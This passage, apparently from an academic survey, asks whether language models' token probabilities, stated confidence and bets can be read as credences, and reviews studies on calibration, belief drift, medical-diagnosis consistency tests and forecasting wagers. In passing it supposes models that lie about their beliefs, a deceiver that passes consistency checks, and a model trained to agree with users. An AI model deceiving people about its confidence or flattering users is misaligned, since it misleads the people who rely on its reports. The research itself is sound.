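Models sometimes choose the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. In comparisons without a clear preference, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and they found that this made the fitted utilities predict other choices better. But a model that ignored the options and always answered "A" would produce the same split, so a tie with a tautology could mean either that the model is indifferent or that it ignored the options.

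The evidence on how much a prompt's wording affects a model's answers seems to conflict. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities were highly correlated across changes in language, phrasing, labels and surrounding text. Khan and colleagues tested five models on survey questions and found that reversing the order of the answer options often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. When they had models rate cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles, asking for reasons before the ratings changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

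Both findings can be true. Rewording a question is unlikely to change whether a model prefers a kayak to an asteroid impact, and a list with many such easy comparisons will show a high correlation even if the answers to the close ones change. The test with compound sentences depends on close comparisons, such as whether "not in 2029" ranks just below the tautology. The experimenter should therefore write each sentence in several equivalent ways, treat the spread in the results as measurement error, and draw conclusions only from differences larger than that spread. If the spread is as large as the distance between $A$ and $B$, the test is inconclusive.

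The type of question should also stay the same. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveler's or renter's preferences. They asked how much the person would pay for one flight, apartment or hotel room, and what change in price would make the person indifferent between two. If someone would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, a $50 difference in price should make them indifferent. The models' answers were far from this pattern, even when averaged over repeated questions. The models were judging another person's preferences, not their own, but the results show that utilities inferred from one type of question may not fit the answers to another.

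### A shared language

Davidson designed his method for an interpreter who does not yet understand the speaker. An experimenter who writes "or" and "not" in an English prompt has already assumed what the model means by them. But the experimenter can treat this assumption as a hypothesis and test it against the model's rankings. The farmer, who found rain and a cow in the barn equally welcome, ranked them higher when they were joined by "and" and lower when they were joined by "or". If a model instead ranked "or" sentences about two equally welcome events above both events, that would be evidence that it was treating "or" like "and".

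The same reply is less convincing for the word "prefer". A model that understood the word as "would be expected to choose" could give answers that satisfied every rule in the test, and the experimenter would mistake a prediction for a desire. To avoid relying on the word, the experimenter could let the model's choice determine which sentence becomes true in a simulated environment where the model is already pursuing some goal. The experimenter would then have to make sure the model understood what its choice would do.

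## Whether next-token probabilities are credences

A next-token probability takes one lookup and is already a number between 0 and 1, whereas deriving a credence from a model's rankings takes many comparisons between sentences. If next-token probabilities were credences, an interpreter could learn what a model believes without asking it to choose anything, and could then infer its utilities from its decisions.

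The main argument for treating a next-token probability as a credence is that it doesn't depend on how well the model can describe itself. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out that token probabilities come directly from the distribution the model has learned, while a stated probability relies on an accurate self-report. Token probabilities also carry information about what is true. A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence suggests, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are often calibrated when a single token settles the answer, as in a multiple-choice question.

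### Predicting text and believing a proposition

Next-token probabilities are hard to treat as credences because they concern which text comes next rather than what is true. Suppose a model is predicting the reply to a forum post that asks whether Vikings wore horned helmets in battle. Many people think they did, though historians disagree. If 84% of the forum's members would answer yes, a perfect predictor of text gives "yes" a probability of 0.84, even if everything else it has learned about Vikings suggests that the answer is no.

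Keeling and Street reject reading "the model is 84% confident" as only shorthand for a claim about tokens, though that reading would let researchers avoid the problem. They argue that researchers attribute credences in propositions such as "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", which isn't about tokens.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a deeper reason to doubt that next-token probabilities are credences. They argue that models trained only on text generally have no beliefs, but that models fine-tuned for truthfulness might. A false belief is defective, whereas falsely imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant is not. Training on text alone makes a model's internal states better or worse only according to how well they help to predict text, so even a detailed internal picture of the world could be false without being defective,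 provided it predicted the text well. They acknowledge that fine-tuning for truthfulness has a limit, because human raters can reward only what the raters themselves believe to be true. An interpretationist could reject the whole argument, since on that view a state counts as a belief because attributing it helps to explain and predict behaviour, whatever the training was for.

### From tokens to propositions

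The most literal way to get a probability for a sentence is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens. This makes long sentences improbable whether or not they are true. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean, $p^{1/T}$ for a sentence of $T$ tokens with joint probability $p$, which gives 0.8 again in this example. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this correction as part of the natural extension of a classifier's confidence to generated text. But the result still measures how predictable the wording is. "It's raining" and "Water is descending from the clouds" are true in almost the same circumstances, but the first is much more likely to appear in a text.

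Hofweber and colleagues instead ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and compare the ways it might agree with the ways it might disagree. Let $as(p)$ be the total probability of every reply that expresses assent, such as "yes", "yeah" or "I couldn't agree more", and $ds(p)$ the total for dissent. The model's credence is then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}.$$

Dividing by the sum leaves out replies that avoid the question. The definition also leaves out replies like "I am quite sure that $p$", because these comment on the model's confidence as well as assenting. Whether such comments match the model's credence should remain an open question. In practice, an interpreter can count only "yes" and "no" and hope that other replies would make little difference. The definition covers only beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so it would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

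Some questions have no yes-or-no answer. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues add up the probabilities of all replies with the same meaning. If $B$ is a function that sorts each reply $z$ to a question $x$ into a class $k$, the probability of the class is

$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

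Researchers can't list every possible reply, so they sample many at temperature 1 and have another language model reduce each to a short answer. If 84 of 100 replies amount to "Paris", the estimated confidence is 0.84. Sorting replies by meaning requires some of the interpretation that Davidson wanted to explain.

Yes-or-no questions and sampled answers can give different credences in the same proposition. In an example from Keeling and Street, a model asked 100 times who directed *Fight Club* names Fincher 40 times, Coppola 35 times and Tarantino 25 times. These frequencies add up to 1 whatever the model believes, so their sum is no evidence that its beliefs are coherent. Three yes-or-no questions about the same directors could give credences of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 1.6, although only one person directed the film.

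### One answer, several numbers

Suppose an interpreter asks a model "Is it the case that Vikings wore horned helmets in battle?" and the model gives the next token "Yes" probability 0.60, "yes" 0.20, "No" 0.10 and "no" 0.05. Other tokens share the remaining 0.05. If the interpreter counts both spellings of each answer and ignores the other tokens, the credence is 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84. The table shows how other decisions by the interpreter would change this figure.

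| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Count all four tokens at temperature 1 | 0.84 |
| Count only the capitalized words | 0.86 |
| Don't divide by the total for yes and no | 0.80 |
| Set the temperature to 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Set the temperature to 2 | 0.69 |

Temperature has the largest effect, because changing it from 1 to $\tau$ raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ before rescaling, but this gives the model no new information about Vikings. Temperature 1 is the most defensible setting for a base model, because training adjusts the probabilities at that temperature.

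Dividing by the total can also hide how rarely a model answers. A model that declines 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% between yes and no in the same proportions still gets a credence of 0.84.

The model's credences in a proposition and its negation may not add up to 1. If the model gives "yes" a share of 0.30 when asked whether Vikings did *not* wear horned helmets, its two credences add up to 1.14. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow this. They hold that a rational believer's credences in a proposition and its negation should add up to 1, but that credences that don't are still credences.

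The rest of the prompt can matter even more. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the length-corrected probability of the same answers after different prompts, using five open-weight models and four sets of questions. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The average was lower after the bare question partly because a model may reply to it in a full sentence, which makes a short answer less probable even when the sentence would give the same answer. The instructions caused most of the effect on their comparisons of confidence measures, and moving the label "Answer:" made little difference. The prompt generally mattered less when the models chose a lettered option, but some models favor particular letters.

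### Three readings of 0.84

The 0.84 could be the model's credence about text, namely that an affirmative reply will follow the question. It could be the model's credence that Vikings wore horned helmets. Or it could be the frequency of a choice, because sampling the model at temperature 1 produces "yes" in 84% of the replies that are either "yes" or "no".

An interpreter can begin to separate a model's credence about what a speaker will say from its credence about Vikings by changing the speaker in the prompt. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.84 when a forum member is answering and 0.03 when a historian is. Then 0.84 was probably the model's credence that a forum member would say "yes". Its credence about Vikings should stay much the same whoever is speaking, unless the change of speaker gives the model evidence about Vikings.

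Choice frequency comes apart from credence when an agent has a reason to answer correctly. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.84 in the proposition, and it receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it says yes with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.84\,q + 0.16\,(1-q) = 0.16 + 0.68\,q.$$

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.84 that the answer to a question is yes, and it scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It should always say yes, which gives it an expected score of 0.84. If it said yes 84% of the time, its expected score would be only about 0.73. An agent with a credence of 0.55 should also always say yes, so from the frequency of its answers we could infer only that its credence was above one half.

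An interpreter using a noisy choice rule can't recover the credence without knowing the amount of noise. With the logit rule and the same rewards, a model that says yes 84% of the time could have a credence of about 0.58 if the noise parameter $\beta$ is 0.1, or about 0.91 if $\beta$ is 0.5. The interpreter also needs to know the utilities. If a correct "no" earned six times as much as a correct "yes", an agent with a credence of 0.84 should say no, because 0.16 × 6 = 0.96, which is more than 0.84. A model whose training rewarded it for agreeing with users might say yes more often than its credence justifies.

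### What post-training does to calibration

When a model learns to predict text, its penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. If the reply in the training text is "yes" 84% of the time and the model gives "yes" a probability of $q$, its average penalty is $-0.84\ln q - 0.16\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest when $q$ is 0.84. Text prediction therefore pushes a model towards matching the frequencies in its training text, whereas it would learn to always give the more likely answer if it were rewarded for correct answers.

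Nakkiran and colleagues use a related argument to explain why base models are calibrated about the meanings of their answers as well as about single tokens. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which it is 70% confident. It could reduce its average penalty by assigning less probability to its favored answer on those questions, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved one step of the argument and weaker versions of the others.

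They also tested its predictions on models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned before answering. Before a model works through a math problem, it may be unable to predict which answer it will reach, so it can't correct its confidence in advance.

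These results make it harder to apply the definition that Hofweber and colleagues propose. Base models' token probabilities are better calibrated, but on their view these models generally have no beliefs for the probabilities to measure. Fine-tuning for truthfulness may give a model beliefs, but if it rewards correct answers, it can also push the probability of the favored answer toward 1 whatever the model's credence. A defender could reply that the fine-tuned model has become overconfident, as people can be. If so, the model should also be overconfident in its bets and decisions.

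Post-training can improve calibration if developers design it to. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a method called CalibSFT reduced the average squared error of reasoning models' confidence from 0.31 to 0.23 on kinds of questions that the training hadn't covered. The test did use token probabilities to measure confidence, but only those of the digits in a number the model was writing to state its confidence. Good calibration also doesn't prove that a model has credences. Keeling and Street cite a 2022 warning by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

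### After the model has reasoned

For a model that reasons before answering, the overall probability of answer $a$ to question $x$ is an average over every piece of reasoning $z$ it might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, z).$$

Suppose the model's reasoning about Vikings favors yes in 85% of runs, and "yes" then has a probability of 0.98. In the other 15%, the reasoning favors no, and "yes" then has a probability of 0.05. The average is 0.84, but an interpreter who looked at any single run would find either 0.98 or 0.05. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) estimates such averages by sampling several pieces of reasoning and combining the support each gives to an answer.

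The probabilities a model gives an answer before and after reasoning could both be credences, the first belonging to the model and the second to a particular instance that has finished reasoning. But a probability of 0.98 after reasoning may show only that the model is about to repeat its own conclusion. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested this by having a vision-language model reason about and answer 200 visual math problems repeatedly, with its earlier work still in its context. The first answers showed noticeable uncertainty, but from the second round on, the answers' probabilities were close to 1. In a separate test on questions about images, reasoning that mentioned the chosen answer more often tended to make that answer more probable, even when it was wrong.

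A person who has just written "so the answer is yes" will also almost certainly write "yes" next, even if the argument was doubtful. Averaging over many runs avoids this problem, but the result is still a frequency of answers, with the ambiguity already described. It isn't necessarily calibrated either, since the sampling method Nakkiran and colleagues used already averages over reasoning.

### Comparisons with stated and sampled confidence

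Researchers usually compare measures of confidence by how well they predict which answers are correct, and before 2025 their conclusions conflicted. Kim and Kang show that the choice of prompt could explain some of the disagreement. One of their metrics is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless measure would score 0.5. Stated confidence scored 0.702, while the token probabilities of the same answers scored 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answers. The better measure changed with the prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only clear reversals. The models mostly had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, though the effect also appeared in four larger ones.

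Stated confidence had its own weaknesses. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the models' stated confidence was on average 0.114 higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for another accepted form, but only 0.056 higher for the correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. For reasoning models, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that stated confidence usually performs worse than token probabilities in models trained with reinforcement learning.

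Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, compared all three measures on two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Some prompts included a passage that reached the right answer by guesswork or from a vague memory. This poor evidence slightly raised the models' token-based and sampled confidence but had no significant effect on their stated confidence. This may be because a model is more likely to produce an answer that appears in its prompt, whether or not the prompt gives a good reason to believe it.

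None of these comparisons directly tests which measure is the model's credence, because something can predict whether a model will answer correctly without being a degree of belief. The length of the question might be one such predictor.

### Whether the probabilities change as a Bayesian's would

Credences should also respond correctly to evidence. In an early test, Betz and Richardson (2023, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*) trained 60 small models on an artificial language in which each sentence places one object before or after another. To measure a model's credence that $a$ comes before $b$, they hid the word for "before" and recorded the probability the model assigned to it.

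The training texts came from 15 simulated authors, each with consistent opinions. The models' credences in a sentence and its negation added up to about 1, but the credences depended on the order in which the models read the evidence. Further training on texts the models had written made their credences more coherent. When such a model learned something that contradicted its earlier beliefs, it adjusted related beliefs in roughly the right direction. Betz and Richardson called the models "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". Their setting makes it unusually easy to treat a token probability as a credence, because every sentence in the training texts states something its author believes, whereas ordinary text also contains jokes, fiction and lies.

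More recent tests use the martingale property, which requires an agent's current credence to equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. An agent that expects to be more confident tomorrow, whatever it learns, should already be more confident today. A Bayesian's initial belief therefore wouldn't predict which way that belief will change, and *Martingale Score* (2025) checks whether a model's initial belief predicts this when the model reasons.

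Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all their previous answers in view. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.84. If that probability rises to 0.88 after the model writes "yes" and falls to 0.63 after it writes "no", the average, weighted by how likely each answer is, is 0.84 × 0.88 + 0.16 × 0.63 = 0.84, the same as the starting probability. If the two later probabilities are instead 0.95 and 0.70, the average is 0.91, so the model's probability drifts upward on average without any new information about the question.

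Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities drifted in this way over roughly the first five answers and then settled. First showing the model a few separately sampled answers reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning it to make its early probabilities match its later ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues compare the drift to a warm-up period and suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief it can't express immediately.

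Their accuracy results count against that suggestion. On a test of common sense, Llama answered 78% of questions correctly when asked directly. When the researchers used its settled probabilities instead, it got 50% right without sample answers and 78% with five. The belief the model settles into thus depends on how the researchers start the process, and without sample answers it can be much less accurate than the model's direct answer. Kim, Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that less drift didn't always mean better calibration. An agent that always gave "yes" a probability of 0.84, whatever the question, would satisfy the martingale property perfectly.

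## Testing stated probabilities against bets and decisions

If a stated probability is a model's credence, it should both predict which of the model's answers are correct and explain the model's decisions. Yamin and colleagues test this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They show a model a patient's record and ask for the probability that the patient has some condition. In a separate context window, they show it the same record and ask for a diagnosis. They compare both answers with the patient's true condition, which the model never learns.

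### Sufficiency and monotonicity

Under the sufficiency condition, a model's decision should carry no information about the patient beyond what its stated probability carries. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses the condition in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 50. If its credence really was 0.3 for all of them, the condition should be equally common in both groups. If 20 of the patients it diagnosed have the condition and only 10 of the others do, its decisions reflected something about the patients that the stated probability left out. In symbols, the condition is

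$$\Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p, a) = \Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p),$$

where $\theta$ is 1 if the patient has the condition, $p$ is the stated probability and $a$ is the decision. The stated probability doesn't have to be accurate. If 30 patients in each group had the condition, the model would be badly calibrated but would still pass.

Under the monotonicity condition, a model with only two options should never diagnose the illness less often as its stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues also let the model defer, and deferral could become more common at first and then rarer, so they use an average over all the options. Let $q_a(p)$ be how often the model chooses option $a$ when it states probability $p$, and let $d_a$ be the utility of that option for an ill patient minus its utility for a healthy one. The average $\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$ should never fall as $p$ rises.

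For example, let $d_a$ be 1 for diagnosing the condition, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling it out. If the model makes these choices 10%, 30% and 60% of the time at a stated probability of 0.2, the average $d_a$ is 0.25. If it makes them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time at 0.6, the average is 0.8. The average rises with the stated probability, so the model passes even though it defers less often.

The experimenter can test either condition without knowing the model's utilities. Whatever they are, each option's expected utility depends on the patient's record only through the model's credence, so the model should make each decision at the same rate for all patients to whom it assigns the same credence. To test monotonicity, the experimenter searches for values of $d_a$ that fit the choices, and the model fails only if there are none. Yamin and colleagues prove that both conditions hold for a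 wide class of nearly rational agents, including those that follow the logit rule.

Yamin and colleagues have to assume that utilities depend only on the decision and whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model considers a missed case worse in an older patient. It may then diagnose more older patients, and if they are ill more often than younger patients with the same stated probability, it will fail the sufficiency condition. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that no observation of the model's decisions could distinguish this preference from a belief about older patients, and they choose to count it as belief. A model could therefore fail because of its values, even if it reported its credence honestly.

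A model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would satisfy the sufficiency condition. Passing both conditions shows only that an agent who really held the stated credences could have produced the same data. A sophisticated deceiver could have produced them too. The test also can't detect a consistent distortion. A model that always reported half its credence would still pass, because the patients would stay in the same groups and the same order.

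### Results for four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. They used 200 cases for each task and repeated the questions five times. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency condition. To see how large the failures were, they trained a statistical model to predict each patient's true condition, first from the stated probability alone and then from both the probability and the decision.

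| Model | Average fall in prediction error from adding the decision | Tasks with clearly monotone choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The failures were small on average for the three stronger models, but they varied between tasks. On the heart disease task, adding the decision reduced the error by 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22.4% for DeepSeek R1. On the fever task, it reduced the error by less than 2% for both models. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the failures.

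Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met the monotonicity condition. Six others were compatible with it, but the data didn't show that choices shifted at every step. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated it.

The models may have failed the sufficiency test because their reports were imprecise, not because they were hiding something. A person who rounded their probabilities would fail in the same way. Suppose a model's credence is 0.4 for one patient and 0.2 for another, but it reports 0.3 for both. If it diagnoses the condition only in the first patient, its decision carries information that its report doesn't.

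### One degree of belief for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder allow for this imprecision by treating a stated probability as one noisy sign of a hidden degree of belief. They ask whether a single number for each case can predict a model's answers to 16 prompts. In three of the prompts, the model judges likelihood by giving a numerical probability, choosing among five probability ranges, or giving a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, it makes a decision.

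The tests used 500 cases in each of three fields. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average response.

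For each case, Smolin and Wilder infer a hidden degree of belief $z$ between 0 and 1. The chance that the model chooses "yes" on decision $j$ depends on $z$ through the formula

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z},$$

where $\beta_j$ is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. If $\alpha_j$ is 1.39 and $\beta_j$ is 1, the model says yes half the time when $z$ is 0.2 and 80% of the time when $z$ is 0.5. If both numbers are five times as large, the switch still happens at 0.2, but the model says yes almost every time at 0.5. Stated probabilities vary around $z$, which ties it to the ordinary probability scale.

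The researchers fitted these formulas on some cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred $z$ from the three judgments of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would score 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number for each case made almost no difference, which is evidence against unrelated tendencies producing the different answers.

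For the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers together. For example, if an observer could order 90% of pairs correctly using all the other answers and 87% using only the stated probability, the stated probability would recover 37 of the 40 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, or about 93%.

Smolin and Wilder also checked whether a model's decisions carried information about the truth that the inferred degree of belief did not. For the most capable models, they found little such information (under 5% on their measure). This check is easier to pass than the one Yamin and colleagues use, because the inferred degree of belief already takes the decisions into account.

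### Equivalent thresholds, costs and bets

Twelve of the decision prompts present the same four problems in three ways. One version sets a threshold, such as screening a patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20%. Another gives the cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm. The third offers a bet that wins $r$ points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. An agent with credence $p$ that maximizes expected points should accept the bet when

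$$p\,r - (1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

The threshold is the same when a missed case is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm, so for such an agent, a bet that wins 4 points is equivalent to an instruction to screen at a threshold of 20%.

For each version, Smolin and Wilder estimated the degree of belief at which a model switched from no to yes. Of the three models they compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest they tested, came closest to the correct thresholds, and its results changed little when they presented the problem differently. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off, and weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms.

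A model may be reluctant to bet because it is risk-averse. Suppose a bet wins 2 points or loses 1, and losing a point is twice as bad for the model as the scoring suggests. It should then accept the bet only when $2p > 2(1-p)$, which raises its threshold from 33% to 50%. A general distortion in the stated probabilities would shift the switching points in all three versions in the same way, so it couldn't explain why a model switches at different points in each.

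These comparisons provide evidence about the scale of the reported probabilities, which the sufficiency and monotonicity conditions can't. If a strong model always reported half its credence, then when the prompt told it to screen at 20%, it would switch at a reported probability of about 10%. Strong models' actual switching points count against such a distortion.

### Bets against a model's own forecasts

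Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, reached a much less favorable conclusion. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model an imaginary $100 to bet, with the site's probability as the market price.

The correct side of a bet at market prices doesn't depend on how much the bettor values each extra dollar. If the market gives an event a probability of 0.454, a ticket that pays $1 if it happens costs 45.4 cents. Anyone who wants more money should bet on the event if their credence is above 0.454 and against it if their credence is lower.

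No model chose the side implied by its own confidence more than 79% of the time, whether the researchers measured confidence by stated or token probabilities. The GPT models chose the opposite side more often than not. But on a simpler bet, where the market gave a fair coin a 25% or 75% chance of landing heads, every model except Gemma 2 9B always took the favorable side.

Noise is unlikely to explain why the models chose the wrong side most of the time, since a model that bet at random would be right about half the time. The models also chose much the same sides when told to value money differently. They may have been following a mistaken rule, such as backing whichever outcome they thought more likely. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.15 and the market gives it 0.05. By the model's estimate, the event is underpriced, so the model should bet on it, but the mistaken rule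 would have it bet against the event. The coin test wouldn't reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that always gave the right answer. They tended to search more when they were less confident, but the relationship was usually moderate, and close to zero for some combinations of model and confidence measure. The researchers also told the models their answers were wrong, to see whether they would stick to the answers they were more confident in. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this fairly consistently, with average rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.88 between confidence and sticking to an answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was only 0.44.

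Pal and colleagues consider two explanations plausible. The usual measures of confidence may miss whatever guides a model's actions, or the model may have no fixed confidence that it uses in every situation. Calibration predicted consistency only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.17 across the experiments, compared with 0.51 for task accuracy.

### Contracts, wagers and penalties

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts to write computer programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, so a model that maximized its expected profit would accept whenever its credence in success was above 50%. The models saw nine contracts in a row and learned the result of each one they accepted. Half the tasks were within the models' abilities.

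All the models were overconfident, but they mostly accepted contracts when their stated probability of success was above a threshold and declined them otherwise. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated probabilities. This evidence is weakened because the models gave the probability and then the decision in the same reply, and a model that has just written "80%" can base its decision on that text. The researchers also chose the threshold that best fit each model's decisions, so a model that accepts nearly every contract will fit some low threshold.

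From the thresholds, they infer that the models were risk-averse. If a model with no winnings so far requires a stated probability of 0.7, and its utility is 0 for staying there and 1 for winning a dollar, then

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3\,U(-1) = 0,$$

which makes the utility of losing a dollar about −2.3. But a model that valued wins and losses equally would make the same decisions if it reported 0.7 when its credence was 0.5. The prompt also told models to decline contracts they weren't confident of completing, which could have raised the threshold by itself.

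In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six other models would answer math and logic questions correctly. They started with 1,000,000 units of an invented currency and could stake between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 were right 74% of the time, compared with 99% for stakes of at least 40,000. The larger stakes do seem to express greater confidence, but some of the difference may come from timing. The models' balances and accuracy both rose from round to round, so they could place larger bets when they were more often right. A stake also can't be converted into a credence by a fixed rule, since it depends on the model's balance and attitude to risk.

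Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for wrong answers and let models abstain. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, for example, answering is worthwhile only when the model's credence in its answer is above 90%. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering when penalties were high. Wang and colleagues found that a simple policy of abstaining based on this confidence would have avoided large losses.

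Stated confidence could also predict a model's behavior without being a credence in the answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used a task in which models could abstain and concluded that their reported confidence reflects their commitment to an answer more than its probability of being correct. A bet on the model's own answer could reflect the same commitment, so the bet and the report might agree and still be weak evidence of that probability.

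### Why the results differ

The papers disagree partly because they use different standards of success. Yamin and colleagues reject a stated probability if the decision adds any detectable information, while Smolin and Wilder ask how well one number predicts many answers. A model could easily fail the first standard and do well on the second. Pal and colleagues check whether a bet is on the correct side of a price, so a small error near that price counts as a complete failure.

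The two studies also used different models and prompts. Pal and colleagues tested nothing newer than Gemini 2.5, while Smolin and Wilder got their strongest results from models released later and always asked for reasoning before the answer. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study were inconsistent too. In the Metaculus experiment, only the betting prompt included a market price, so the model had different evidence when it bet than when it stated its confidence.

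Errors in applying the payoffs can look like disagreement between credence and choice. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two with problems that have a known correct probability and a stated loss for each error. They calculate how much a model would lose by acting on its stated probability, and call this the belief loss. The optimization residual is the difference between the belief loss and the loss from the model's actual decision.

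Suppose a patient's true probability of disease is 0.3, and the loss is 4 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. Testing then has an expected loss of 0.7, and not testing has an expected loss of 1.2. If a model states a probability of 0.1 but orders the test, its belief loss is 0.5, because its stated probability favors not testing. Its optimization residual is −0.5, because its actual decision was better by 0.5 than the one its stated probability favors. A negative residual suggests that the model used a better estimate for the decision than the one it reported. Failures of sufficiency can suggest the same thing.

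Sun and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 the probability, so that it only had to choose an action. It reliably chose the best one with a medium amount of reasoning, but only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning. An interpreter who treated every mismatch as evidence about credence would therefore misread some ordinary mistakes in using the payoffs.

### Whether hypothetical points matter to a model

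A bet reveals a person's credence because the person wants to win. A model can't spend its winnings, and the Metaculus prompts stated that no real money would change hands, so its bets might only describe what a bettor would do. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gives this objection some support, since promising models outcomes they ranked highly didn't improve their work, but telling them to make an effort did.

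One reply is that an adviser doesn't need a stake in the result. Brokers who bet a client's money on a horse still show which horse they think is underpriced, as long as they are trying to follow the client's instructions. Smolin and Wilder put the model in the adviser's position by asking whether it would recommend accepting the bet. The points then represent the client's utilities, and an experimenter can change $r$ to check whether the model uses them. On this evidence, the reply works better for GPT-5.6 Terra than for the weaker models.

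A bet is more like a stated probability when the adviser recommending it has nothing at stake. Economists often pay people for accurate answers so that carelessness or dishonesty will cost them money. Without such stakes, an adviser could misreport a probability and recommend bets that matched it.

Merely describing an incentive seems to have modest effects. Yamin and colleagues told models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, a rule under which honest reporting gives the best expected score. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question. The models may already have been reporting honestly, or they may not have cared about the score. In Todasco's experiment, adding wagers raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

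Another reply is to use decisions that affect the task the model is already doing. A model that is trying to answer a trivia question correctly has a reason to search when it is unsure, whether or not it cares about money. The search experiment by Pal and colleagues used such a decision and still found only moderate agreement between confidence and action. But the prompt didn't specify a penalty for searching, so it doesn't determine how unsure a model should be before it searches.

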